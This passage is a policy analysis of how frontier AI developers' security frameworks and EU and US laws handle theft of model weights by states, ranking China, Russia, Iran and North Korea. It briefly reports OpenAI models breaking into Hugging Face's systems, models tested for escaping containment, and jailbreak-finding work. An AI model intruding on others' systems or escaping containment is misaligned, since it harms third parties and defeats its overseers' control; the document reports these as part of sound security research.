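China raises a different problem, because its AI developers could improve a stolen model. Anthropic leaves some headroom in its tests in case someone steals a model and makes it more capable, but it considers only improvements available to a "moderately resourced group" without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A leading Chinese developer could have both. Russia, Iran and North Korea are much less likely to, so the tests are a better guide to how far they could improve a stolen model.

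Excluding state attackers also depends on Anthropic being able to tell when a model is approaching a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the lower of its two AI research thresholds was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. The exclusion depends on higher thresholds, but deciding whether a model has reached them takes the same kind of judgement.

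### Moderately resourced state programs

Anthropic added the weapons threshold to its policy in version 2.1. It covers programs "with relevant expert teams", which a model might help by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. Anthropic expected a model at this threshold to need its next security level, ASL-4, and said it would explain later what that involved, but version 2.2 did not include the explanation. Both versions describe ASL-4 security only briefly, in connection with AI research, as protection against weight theft by "state-level adversaries".

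A model that could help only mid-level weapons programs would thus still have needed protection against every state, including those with nothing to learn from it. This is partly reasonable, since a stronger state could steal the weights and pass them to a weaker one. But it means the threshold does not justify building a cheaper defence against Iran or North Korea alone.

Iran and North Korea probably fit the description "moderately resourced" better than China or Russia. This is a loose inference, because the phrase describes a weapons program, not a country or its hackers, and a rich country could run a small program. But China has far more biologists and money to draw on than Iran or North Korea, and Russia has what it inherited from the Soviet Union. China and Russia are probably closer to the world-class team at the top of Anthropic's comparison.

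Iran seems the better match of the two. It trains many scientists at its own universities, and sanctions limit what it can spend and import. North Korea is harder to classify. It built nuclear weapons by concentrating scarce resources on one program, and a favoured program in a poor country may have more resources than a neglected one in a rich country. Outsiders also know little about whether North Korea has the expert biology teams described in the threshold.

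If Iran and North Korea do fit, the policy treats them oddly. Below the threshold, Anthropic assumes they would gain little from a stolen model and promises no protection against their targeted attacks. Once a model reaches the threshold, they become the states with the most to gain, and the model needs protection against all states. Some of the defences needed take years to build, so leaving states out while models are weak is a reasonable way to save money only if Anthropic foresees the threshold and starts work on those defences long before the tests require them.

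### States in version 3

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, changed what Anthropic promises and introduced a section of recommendations for the whole industry. In version 3.4, Anthropic keeps these recommendations separate from its own plans and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

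For security, the two columns of version 3.4 differ most where states matter most.

| What the model can do | Attackers in the recommendation | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
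| Replace the rare experts needed to make new ones | Well-resourced threat actors | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Anyone, including teams with the backing of "top-tier states" | Research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and close monitoring of internal work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

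These thresholds no longer mention moderately resourced state programs. The nearest equivalent is a "well-resourced team". Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities. Russia, Iran, North Korea and China could all fund that, as could a large company. The weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, while the 2025 versions also covered nuclear and radiological ones. This change makes the thresholds a poorer guide to what Iran or North Korea, both better known for their nuclear programs, might want from a model.

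Anthropic now distinguishes between states only by the phrase "top-tier states", which it does not define. China would surely qualify. Russia probably would as a hacking power, though less clearly as an AI power, and Iran and North Korea probably would not. Their exact ranking matters little in practice, because the recommendation covers every user or team, "including" those with top-tier state backing, and a developer that could stop the strongest states would not need to know exactly where the others ranked.

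SL4 does not quite match that ambition, because RAND reserves SL5 for defending against the top-priority operations of the strongest states. A developer at SL4 could not credibly claim to stop China or Russia from stealing a model that either government badly wanted. SL4 would be better suited to stopping Iran or North Korea, which would struggle to mount an operation much larger than those it should stop.

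Anthropic says developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. This condition could also separate the countries, because attackers under such a regime would not have to count as threats to each other's weights. If China joined one and Russia, Iran and North Korea stayed out, a developer would only need to defend against the strongest of those three. How capable Russia is compared with China would then matter a great deal, but a single tier for states lets developers ignore that difference.

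Anthropic does not promise in its own plan to stop a targeted state attack. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum, but it built those for a standard that excludes such attacks. It makes a stronger commitment for one situation, in which it has a model that can automate AI research, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry recommendations, and delay development as needed. That situation may never arise, because several companies are near the front of AI development.

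Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approves of the policy's reference to SL4 and its attention to insiders, but regards the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. That description is fair where state attackers are concerned. The 2025 versions required state-level security for certain models without defining it. Version 3.4 describes that security much more clearly but no longer requires Anthropic to provide it.

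### The roadmap and the risk reports

Version 3 moved much of the detail into two other kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic can change and says are not hard commitments. One goal was to launch what it calls moonshot projects, which under version 3.4 include research into unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the planned projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones, but launching the research does not mean that it has produced a working defence.

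In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, partly in the hope of staying ahead of state-sponsored teams that try to get around its safeguards. It completed the goal on October 6, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system addresses states that misuse Claude as customers and would not stop them from stealing the weights, although a state that can get what it wants through a jailbreak has less reason to steal them.

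Anthropic plans to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each must describe the security measures for every model it covers and assess the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses model weight security in its analysis of misaligned AI systems. Anthropic may redact these reports for public safety or to meet national security restrictions. Details of defences against a foreign intelligence service are obvious candidates for redaction, so the public may learn least about defences against the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out.

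The policy has also become more pressing since July. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item from November, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy before its stock market listing. If that part is the threshold for automated research, the recommendation to defend against teams backed by top-tier states now applies to a model Anthropic already has.

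## Security standards of other developers, the EU code and US law

Unlike most of its competitors, Anthropic lists the attackers that its ASL-3 standard leaves out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats security for model weights as a common element. The policies differ in how much they disclose about which attackers that security should stop.

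Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its requirements to RAND's levels, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security practices without sorting attackers. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* all date from 2025. None of the six companies names a country as an attacker.

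| Framework | What triggers stronger security | Attackers in scope | Attackers left out | RAND level | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026: misuse | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | States, in effect | SL2 with additions | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1: AI research | Speeding up AI progress, or automating research teams | Those implied by RAND's levels | None stated | SL3, then SL4 | None |
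| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI research | "External and internal adversaries" | None stated | None | None |
| Meta, 2025 | High or critical risk in weapons or cyber | Hackers in general | None stated | None | None |
| Microsoft, 2025 | High or critical risk in weapons, cyber or AI autonomy | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, at high risk | States, in effect, at high risk | Resembles SL3 | None |
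| Amazon, 2025 | Critical thresholds in weapons, cyber or AI research | Anyone without authorisation | None stated | None | None |
| xAI, 2025 | One standard, without a separate trigger | Motivated non-state attackers | States, in effect | None | None |

Meta said that if a model reached its highest risk level, it would stop development and let only a small number of experts access the model. These measures would help against any attacker, but Meta named no type of attacker that outsiders could test its defences against. Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is roughly RAND's OC3. For critical-risk models, it expected to need hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave. RAND recommends such limits against leading state operations, so Microsoft may have had states in mind, though it did not promise to stop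 them.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind bases its framework on "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. It recommends that the whole industry meet a minimum security level for each one.

These security levels follow RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so a Google DeepMind model at SL4 may not have the four independent layers of security that RAND would expect. Google DeepMind has also added its own level, 2+, which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes this level as a higher bar for misuse risks.

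The added measures may include a team dedicated to insider risks, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. They may also include exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers such as advanced persistent threats. These exercises should improve the defences, but including them is not a claim that the defences would stop such attackers.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
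|---|---|---|
| Help low- to medium-resourced actors cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Those who would gain most are unlikely to threaten theft at the level of RAND's OC3 |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make costlier security "likely not warranted" |
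| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, though the weights alone are only part of the system |
| Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable models |

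The argument about weapons works well for terrorists, because a small group with little money would gain a lot from the model but probably could not steal it. It works badly for a state whose hackers are better than its weapons scientists, which may be true of North Korea, at least in biology. If North Korea counts as "medium resourced", it is among the actors that the model would help most, and it could mount operations well above OC3 to steal it. Iran raises the same problem. Google DeepMind does not explain whether "medium resourced" includes governments, and it has no separate threshold for state weapons programs like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

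Google DeepMind acknowledges that a state might want the model for cyberattacks, but it expects defenders to use AI to find and fix flaws, which would make a stolen model less useful over time. This is plausible for a web browser that updates itself within days, but less convincing for a power company that runs ten-year-old software, because a thief could use the stolen model long before the company replaced its systems. If the expectation is wrong, the harm also depends on who stole the model. Russia already has skilled hackers and would mostly gain speed and volume, while a weaker state might become able to carry out attacks that it otherwise could not.

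Google DeepMind asks for defences that match the scale of a state attack only when a model could automate AI research. It says it is worried about an actor "with adequate computational resources", which describes China much better than Iran or North Korea. Russia also has far less computing power than China. But a country short of chips could still steal the model to sell it, so a chip shortage is a poor reason to leave a country out of the defence plan.

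### A year-long operation against Google DeepMind

If North Korea assigned 100 people to steal one of Google DeepMind's models and gave them a year and $10 million, the operation would be OC4 by RAND's definitions.

If the model had crossed only the cyber threshold, the attackers would face level 2+ protection. Google DeepMind does not claim that this level would stop them. If the model had also begun to accelerate AI research, it would have SL3 protection, which should stop a crime syndicate but was not designed for an attack of this size. The recommended level would match the attack only at the automation threshold, where it is SL4.

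The result would be the same if Iran or Russia mounted an operation of this size. Russia is more likely than Iran or North Korea to be able to mount a much larger one, but Google DeepMind does not recommend SL5 for any of its thresholds. The difference between Russia and the other two countries therefore matters only for the most capable models. For less capable models, a developer following the framework would have no assurance against a targeted operation by any of the three.

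Even Google DeepMind's recommended security levels are not firm commitments. The company can accept weaker security if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It reasons that one company's security does little good if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. That is true, but the least careful developer could then lower the standard for everyone. The company says its own security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

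### A promise that stops at non-state attackers

xAI drew a simpler line in 2025. It promised security sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Unlike Google DeepMind, it did not promise stronger protection as its models became more capable, so a model that could automate AI research would have had the same stated level of defence as an ordinary chatbot.

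This promise depends on who the attacker works for, and a defender often cannot tell. Suppose a Russian criminal gang breaks into a developer's network to steal customer data and finds the weights. xAI's promise covers this attack. If an intelligence officer had asked the gang to look for the weights, the promise arguably would not cover it, even if the gang used the same tools and made the same mistakes. Investigators might need months to work out whether an officer was involved, and might never succeed.

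xAI's promise would also cover hacking from the three countries unevenly. It would cover much of the hacking that comes from Russia, where many criminal hackers don't take orders from the government. North Korea keeps its hackers under state control, so almost none of what they do would be covered. Even a North Korean group trying leaked passwords on thousands of companies would fall outside the promise. Anthropic's standard is broader in this respect because it includes untargeted attacks by states.

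Defences good enough for a determined gang would also stop a state's less ambitious attempts. xAI would probably have withstood a three-week phishing campaign by an Iranian officer, but the company had not promised to withstand a dedicated team working for a year, whether the team came from Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### OpenAI's unsorted attackers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it can help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, or if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching High in any area triggers the same security controls.

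The controls OpenAI requires are sensible but general. They include overlapping layers of defence, strong login checks, limited access for each employee, continuous monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI aligns them with established information security standards, such as ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue of controls, but does not cite RAND's security levels or any category of state attacker. It also requires its security team to keep a threat model, an analysis of who might attack and how. This threat model may well distinguish Russia from Iran, but outsiders have not seen it, so they cannot test OpenAI's defences against it.

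Using one set of controls for all three areas also ignores differences in what thieves want. Terrorists would be most interested in a model that helps novices make weapons, while an intelligence service would probably prefer one that finds software flaws. OpenAI describes the danger at its High threshold for biology as more frequent attacks by non-state actors. Defences against gangs and insiders might be enough for a model that crossed only that threshold, but they would be much less adequate for one that an intelligence service wanted.

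OpenAI gave even less detail about what should happen at the Critical level. In all three areas, it said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. A critique of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models at this level. The gap did not matter while such models were hypothetical, but OpenAI had to deal with it in August 2026.

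### What Astra's Critical rating required

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI tightened its security controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the tighter controls.

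On August 18, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The headline refers to a July incident in which OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, and released the model two days later, before finishing the rewrite.

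Little is public about how the weights themselves are protected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. Workloads that did not comply had to stop until they did. OpenAI's announcements in August and September did not tie these measures to a RAND level or to any group of attackers. The company keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal, partly to avoid helping attackers, so its private requirements may be more precise.

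It is also hard to tell how much was new. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with new laws, already listed encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An agency that took over the computer, or obtained the keys from an employee, might still be able to copy the weights.

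OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious use of Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra. It did not list theft separately, although several of its protections against malicious use, such as screening requests and restricting risky accounts, would not work on a stolen copy.

Astra would be valuable to a hacking agency. OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, with no further expert guidance. It built a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. It also broke the internal security of an operating system within 12 hours. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened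 targets.

A state that stole Astra and could run it without safeguards might produce its own zero-days. Russia presumably has a stock of them already, so Iran and North Korea could gain more relative to their current capabilities. The advantage would shrink as software makers used similar models to fix their products, but OpenAI initially planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

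Some controls OpenAI built to contain its own models would also hinder a thief. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described networks designed so that a single break-in could not open a path to the internet. The company also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommended training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment.

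An intruder who wanted to copy terabytes of weights from the training cluster would face the same barriers. This is encouraging because RAND found that air gaps hold up well even against OC4. But OpenAI's barriers rely on network and cloud controls, and may be weaker than full physical separation. A model also has to leave the training cluster before customers can use it. A state could instead attack the servers that answer customers' requests, which need both the weights and a connection to the outside world.

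Astra's Critical rating led to delays and stronger protection for the weights, but OpenAI did not publicly claim that it could stop a targeted operation by Russia, Iran or North Korea. The framework's original wording would have allowed OpenAI to require that ability before it resumed development.

### The EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers more choice over which attackers to defend against than its drafters first intended. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The final version, from July 2025, requires a developer of the most capable models to set a security goal that specifies the attackers its protections should stop. These must include outside non-state attackers, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

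States are not on the mandatory part of the EU code's list of attackers, and count only as "other" attackers if the developer expects them. A company like OpenAI or Google DeepMind could hardly claim in good faith to expect no interest from foreign intelligence services. But the code does not set a level of defence against them, so a developer could expect Russian operations without promising to defeat the most capable ones. It also does not distinguish Russia from Iran, North Korea or China.

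The third draft, from March 2025, was stricter in that it would have required at least RAND's SL3, with protection against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders. It pointed towards SL4 and SL5 for greater dangers. It did not make defence against states the general minimum, but it would have given regulators a common scale for comparing companies. The final code lets each developer choose its own security goal, so one company could plan for a North Korean operation and another only for a criminal gang.

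The code exempts developers from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense because Russia, Iran and North Korea would have little reason to steal such a model when they could download a better one.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of its safety and security plans under the code. It covers encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening and restrictions on outgoing data. OpenAI also promises to protect weights from unauthorised access, but the summary does not specify which attackers these measures should stop. The full plan may be more specific, but until companies publish their security goals, customers and researchers cannot tell whether the code has led any of them to prepare for attacks by a state.

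### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek fines if they do not follow it.

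"People outside the company" covers both the Russian military and an amateur hacker, and the law requires no particular strength of defence against either. OpenAI also uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. It could breach its own published commitments if it stopped encrypting its unreleased weights. But if a foreign agency stole a model even though OpenAI had done everything it listed, the theft alone would not show that the company had broken the law.

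SB 53's reporting rules also have a weakness, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A state that stole a model for espionage might never cause a traceable death or injury. The developer would then have no duty under these rules to report the theft to California, although other laws might apply. Public records under SB 53 will therefore be poor evidence of how often states steal weights.

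New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. That phrase could easily have covered state agencies, though it would have treated them all alike. Amendments after the governor signed the bill brought it much closer to California's law, which emphasises published frameworks. Neither law requires a separate defence against Russia, Iran or North Korea, or sets a minimum level of defence against state attackers in general.

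A developer that knows which attackers it can stop could disclose this under either law, and the disclosure would become an enforceable promise. But enforceability gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promise vague. A company that publicly claimed to stop most Iranian operations would take on a legal risk that a competitor could avoid by listing only its security measures, such as locks and passwords.

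### The defence authorisation act

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to include the requirements in its contracts. The framework must address insiders, compromised suppliers, tampering and theft, and be stricter where the risk to national security is greater. It could therefore become much more demanding than the state laws, but it would bind only military suppliers, not every frontier developer.

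The intelligence provisions in the same act come closest to addressing state theft directly. They direct the National Security Agency to prepare guidance on protecting advanced AI from nation-states and other well-resourced attackers. This mandate groups all states together with the strongest non-state attackers, and companies can decline to follow the guidance. But because the agency can draw on classified intelligence, its guidance could help a company decide whether a plan that would stop Iran would also stop Russia.

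Elsewhere, the act restricts the department's use of AI from companies in "covered nations", a term in US procurement law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law groups these countries because the United States regards them all as adversaries. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whose software to keep out of a military network, but it doesn't help a developer estimate which of the four could break into its own network.

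## Schemes that rank countries by name

A few analysts separate China, Russia, Iran and North Korea by skill, which US procurement law does not do. The clearest rankings come from studies of war and national power, which do not consider theft from an AI developer. Writers who do consider such theft mostly name China and say little about the other three.

### Six tiers of attacker

In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers. The board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense. Its 24-person task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings, some from intelligence officials.

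| Tier | What the attacker can do | The board's example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use malicious code that others wrote | A phishing email from a stranger |
| II | Build tools to exploit publicly known flaws | A phishing email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Find and exploit unknown flaws, often to steal data for sale | None |
| IV | Do the same with large, well-funded teams, criminal or state | The Flame virus |
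| V | Create flaws by tampering with products before they reach the customer | Altered hardware |
| VI | Combine hacking with spies, physical access and military means, in many operations at once | Soviet bugging of American typewriters |

The main difference is between Tiers IV and V. Attackers up to Tier IV have to find existing flaws in the target's systems, while Tier V attackers can create new ones, which may take years and billions of dollars. Tier VI states differ from Tier V states mainly in having the people and money to run many complicated operations at once.

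The typewriter case shows how hard such tampering is to detect. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents got 16 altered IBM typewriters into the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. A replacement part looked like the original but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post nearby. The Americans found out only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service. Even then, finding the device took about 25 engineers working six days a week with X-rays. The board thought a modern version was very feasible, in the form of a chip that passes every test and starts leaking data only after a trigger. An AI developer that fills a data centre with imported hardware would find this very hard to rule out.

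The Defense Science Board limited Tiers V and VI to "just a few countries such as the United States, China and Russia". It cites little public evidence for this, especially for Russia. For China, it cites a 2011 report to Congress on economic espionage and a general's 2012 testimony. For Russia, it cites only a history of the typewriter operation, which ended before the Soviet Union dissolved. The board prepared classified versions of its report, so it may have had better evidence than it could publish.

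The tier descriptions mention neither Iran nor North Korea, though the board did call reports of Iran building cyber capabilities troubling, in the same sentence as al-Qaeda videos encouraging attacks on American infrastructure. Iran and North Korea would probably have belonged around Tier IV by the board's criteria. Neither makes many products that American companies buy, so they have fewer chances to tamper with the supply chain. Russia also makes little hardware that American companies buy, but it could still intercept shipments or compromise software. Of the four countries, China has the easiest route to Tier V because it makes much of the world's electronics.

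A country's known operations may also understate its tier. The board warned that the strongest attackers use the simplest method that works, partly to keep their better techniques secret. If a developer catches a Russian group sending crude phishing emails, it can't tell from the emails whether they are close to the group's best effort or whether the group could do much better.

### Major powers and regional powers

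In *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), the Defense Science Board classed Russia and China as major powers and Iran and North Korea as regional or "lesser" powers. It based the distinction on what American defences could achieve. The board expected Russia and China to remain able to carry out catastrophic cyberattacks on US infrastructure for at least five to ten years, even if defences improved. It cited their technical skill, vast resources, intelligence services and ability to influence supply chains and exploit flaws at scale.

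The board thought the United States could prevent Iran and North Korea from gaining the same ability, and that remaining exposed to them would be "unpalatable" because it was avoidable. It therefore recommended relying first on better defences against these two countries, with retaliation as a supplement. It recommended relying heavily on the threat of retaliation against Russia and China, because defences alone would fail.

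This ranking is the most useful one for someone protecting a model, since it separates states by whether a defence could stop them. But a company can't carry out the deterrence half of the strategy. It can report a Chinese or Russian theft to the US government, but it can't threaten either country with sanctions or a counterattack. If the board's division also holds for AI developers, a company might reasonably promise protection against Iran and North Korea while depending on the US government to deter China and Russia.

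The division may not apply as well to the theft of model weights, because the board was concerned with attacks that shut down power, water or banking. It did not count stealing information as a cyberattack, because theft leaves the victim's data and systems intact. It called China's theft of American intellectual property a "costly cyber intrusion" and wanted to deter that too. It was less definite about ordinary espionage, which the United States also practises and which "may or may not provoke a response". A government that secretly copied a model might therefore be less likely to face retaliation than one that caused a blackout.

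The board also described what the United States should aim to do about Iran and North Korea, but that doesn't show that existing defences could stop them. It worried that both countries could buy attack tools as well as build them. Buying tools can raise a country's abilities much faster than training hackers, so a country classed as a regional power in 2017 may be more capable than that by 2026. Although the board divided the four countries into two groups, it counted all of them among the top cyber threats to the United States.

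### National cyber power

*Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, ranks countries on a much broader measure. It compares 15 states, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, mainly qualitatively in seven categories: strategy, command, intelligence gathering, use of and dependence on digital technology, defensive security, international leadership and offensive capability.

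According to C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower?* (2021), countries in the first tier have world-leading strengths in every category, and those in the second have them in some. Third-tier countries have strengths or potential strengths in some categories but significant weaknesses in others. Only the United States is in the first tier. Russia is in the second, with Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel and the United Kingdom. Iran and North Korea are in the third, with India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia and Vietnam.

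Only two of the seven categories, intelligence gathering and offensive capability, bear directly on whether a country could steal a model. A country doesn't need secure networks at home or influence in international bodies to do so. The tiers therefore group some countries that pose very different threats. Russia shares a tier with Canada, and North Korea shares one with Japan.

The institute's comments on each country are more informative. Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) quotes many of them. IISS considered China best placed to join the United States in the first tier, despite China's weak defences. It saw Russia's operations becoming more technically sophisticated. To reach the first tier, Russia would need to improve its security at home, gain a larger share of the global digital market and probably develop more advanced offensive military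 tools. Those requirements are a poor measure of Russia's ability to copy a file from an American company.

IISS judged that Iran lacked the resources, talent and infrastructure for sophisticated offensive operations, although it had used simpler techniques widely and with some success. In the same report, as quoted by The National, IISS also credited Iran with "a relatively high level of operational maturity". The two judgements are compatible if Iranian hackers are well practised with simple tools. That could be enough to get into a developer's network, since even criminal gangs are good at tricking employees, but reaching the weights from there would be harder.

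IISS was harshest about North Korea, the country it found hardest to assess. It described North Korea's techniques as relatively basic and thought the country lacked "the capability for sustained or sophisticated operations". A commentary from RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the low rank to significant weaknesses in areas such as cyber intelligence, which outweighed strengths in offensive operations. Experts told NK News that the ranking underestimated North Korea's hackers. According to Breaking Defense, the retired South Korean general In-Bum Chun had called the country a "cyber superpower". His view is hard to reconcile with the bottom tier, but he and IISS may have been measuring different things, since a poor country with a weak digital economy can still have a dangerous hacking force.

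Sources also disagree about Iran. *The Iranian Cyber Threat* (Freilich, 2024), a study for an Israeli security institute, puts Iran near the top of the second tier of global actors. Freilich may not be using the same tiers as IISS, so this does not necessarily mean that Iran had moved up since 2021. He emphasises how active Iran is and how extensive its espionage has been, but activity is a different measure from technical sophistication.

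The IISS method leaves room for such disputes. OODA Loop's *Don’t Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* describes it as mostly publicly available information and "intuitive analysis". Public information probably favours countries whose operations have been caught and described, while the best operations stay hidden. Beecroft (2021), in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China’s Cyber Capabilities*, objected to newspapers taking comfort from the report's finding that China trailed the United States. A defender outside the US government has even less reason for comfort, because what matters is how its own security team compares with China's hackers.

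The ranking is also more than five years old. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, a second volume reviewed ten other countries and found Germany and the Netherlands the strongest of them. That volume therefore did not update the places of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### The thief in analyses of AI theft

Analysts who write about stolen AI models usually focus more on who could use them than on ranking hackers. The most detailed example is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Its accompanying security forecast uses RAND's levels. The scenario's fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts at about SL2 and is working towards SL3, but is still far from being able to defend against states. China steals its weights in early 2027, using an insider's credentials to copy pieces of the model from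 many servers at once.

In the story, China's leaders give the theft of the model top priority, but OpenBrain's defences are weak enough that the thieves may not need everything an OC5 operation could provide. Kokotajlo and colleagues also give China the computing power to run and improve what it steals. Russia, Iran and North Korea play no part in the theft. Leaving them out is sensible in a story about two countries racing to build better AI, but it isn't evidence that they could not have broken in.

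Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also focuses on China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that American developers protect their research so poorly that they are giving it away to the Chinese government. He worries most that China or another adversary might steal a model able to automate AI research just before that research accelerates. That adversary could be Russia, Iran or North Korea, but he does not assess their chances separately.

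Aschenbrenner assumes a thief with the full powers of a state. His examples of those powers include taking over a phone without its owner clicking anything and sabotaging an air-gapped nuclear facility. An Israeli company sold the phone attack, and press reports attribute the sabotage to the United States and Israel. The examples show what the best attackers can do, but they are a poor guide to the abilities of Iran, which was the target of the sabotage.

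In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to spy on one another's AI projects and to sabotage any that seems close to dominance. They think the threat of sabotage could discourage every side from racing ahead. Their plans for protecting weights focus on keeping dangerous models away from rogue actors, particularly terrorists. This approach separates great powers from weaker attackers, but North Korea fits neither group well because it has state hackers and nuclear weapons yet is not a rival in building advanced AI.

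The SL5 Task Force, a group of security and AI specialists, is working out what a developer would need to withstand attacks in OC5, RAND's top attacker tier, whichever countries belong to it. The aim is to have the measures available when a company or government decides it needs them. If the project succeeds, exactly how Russia ranks against China will matter much less to a company that adopts the measures. Until then, developers still have to decide which states their weaker defences might stop.

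### A warning about Chinese companies

The US government has also singled out China, but over distillation, which copies a model through its outputs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies do not accuse the companies of stealing weights. They think the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction.

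*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for the stronger model in distillation: writing new training examples, revealing its reasoning step by step, cleaning up existing data, and grading the weaker model's answers during training. A company that copies a model this way still needs chips and engineers to train its own, which resembles the original only in the abilities that the company's prompts captured.

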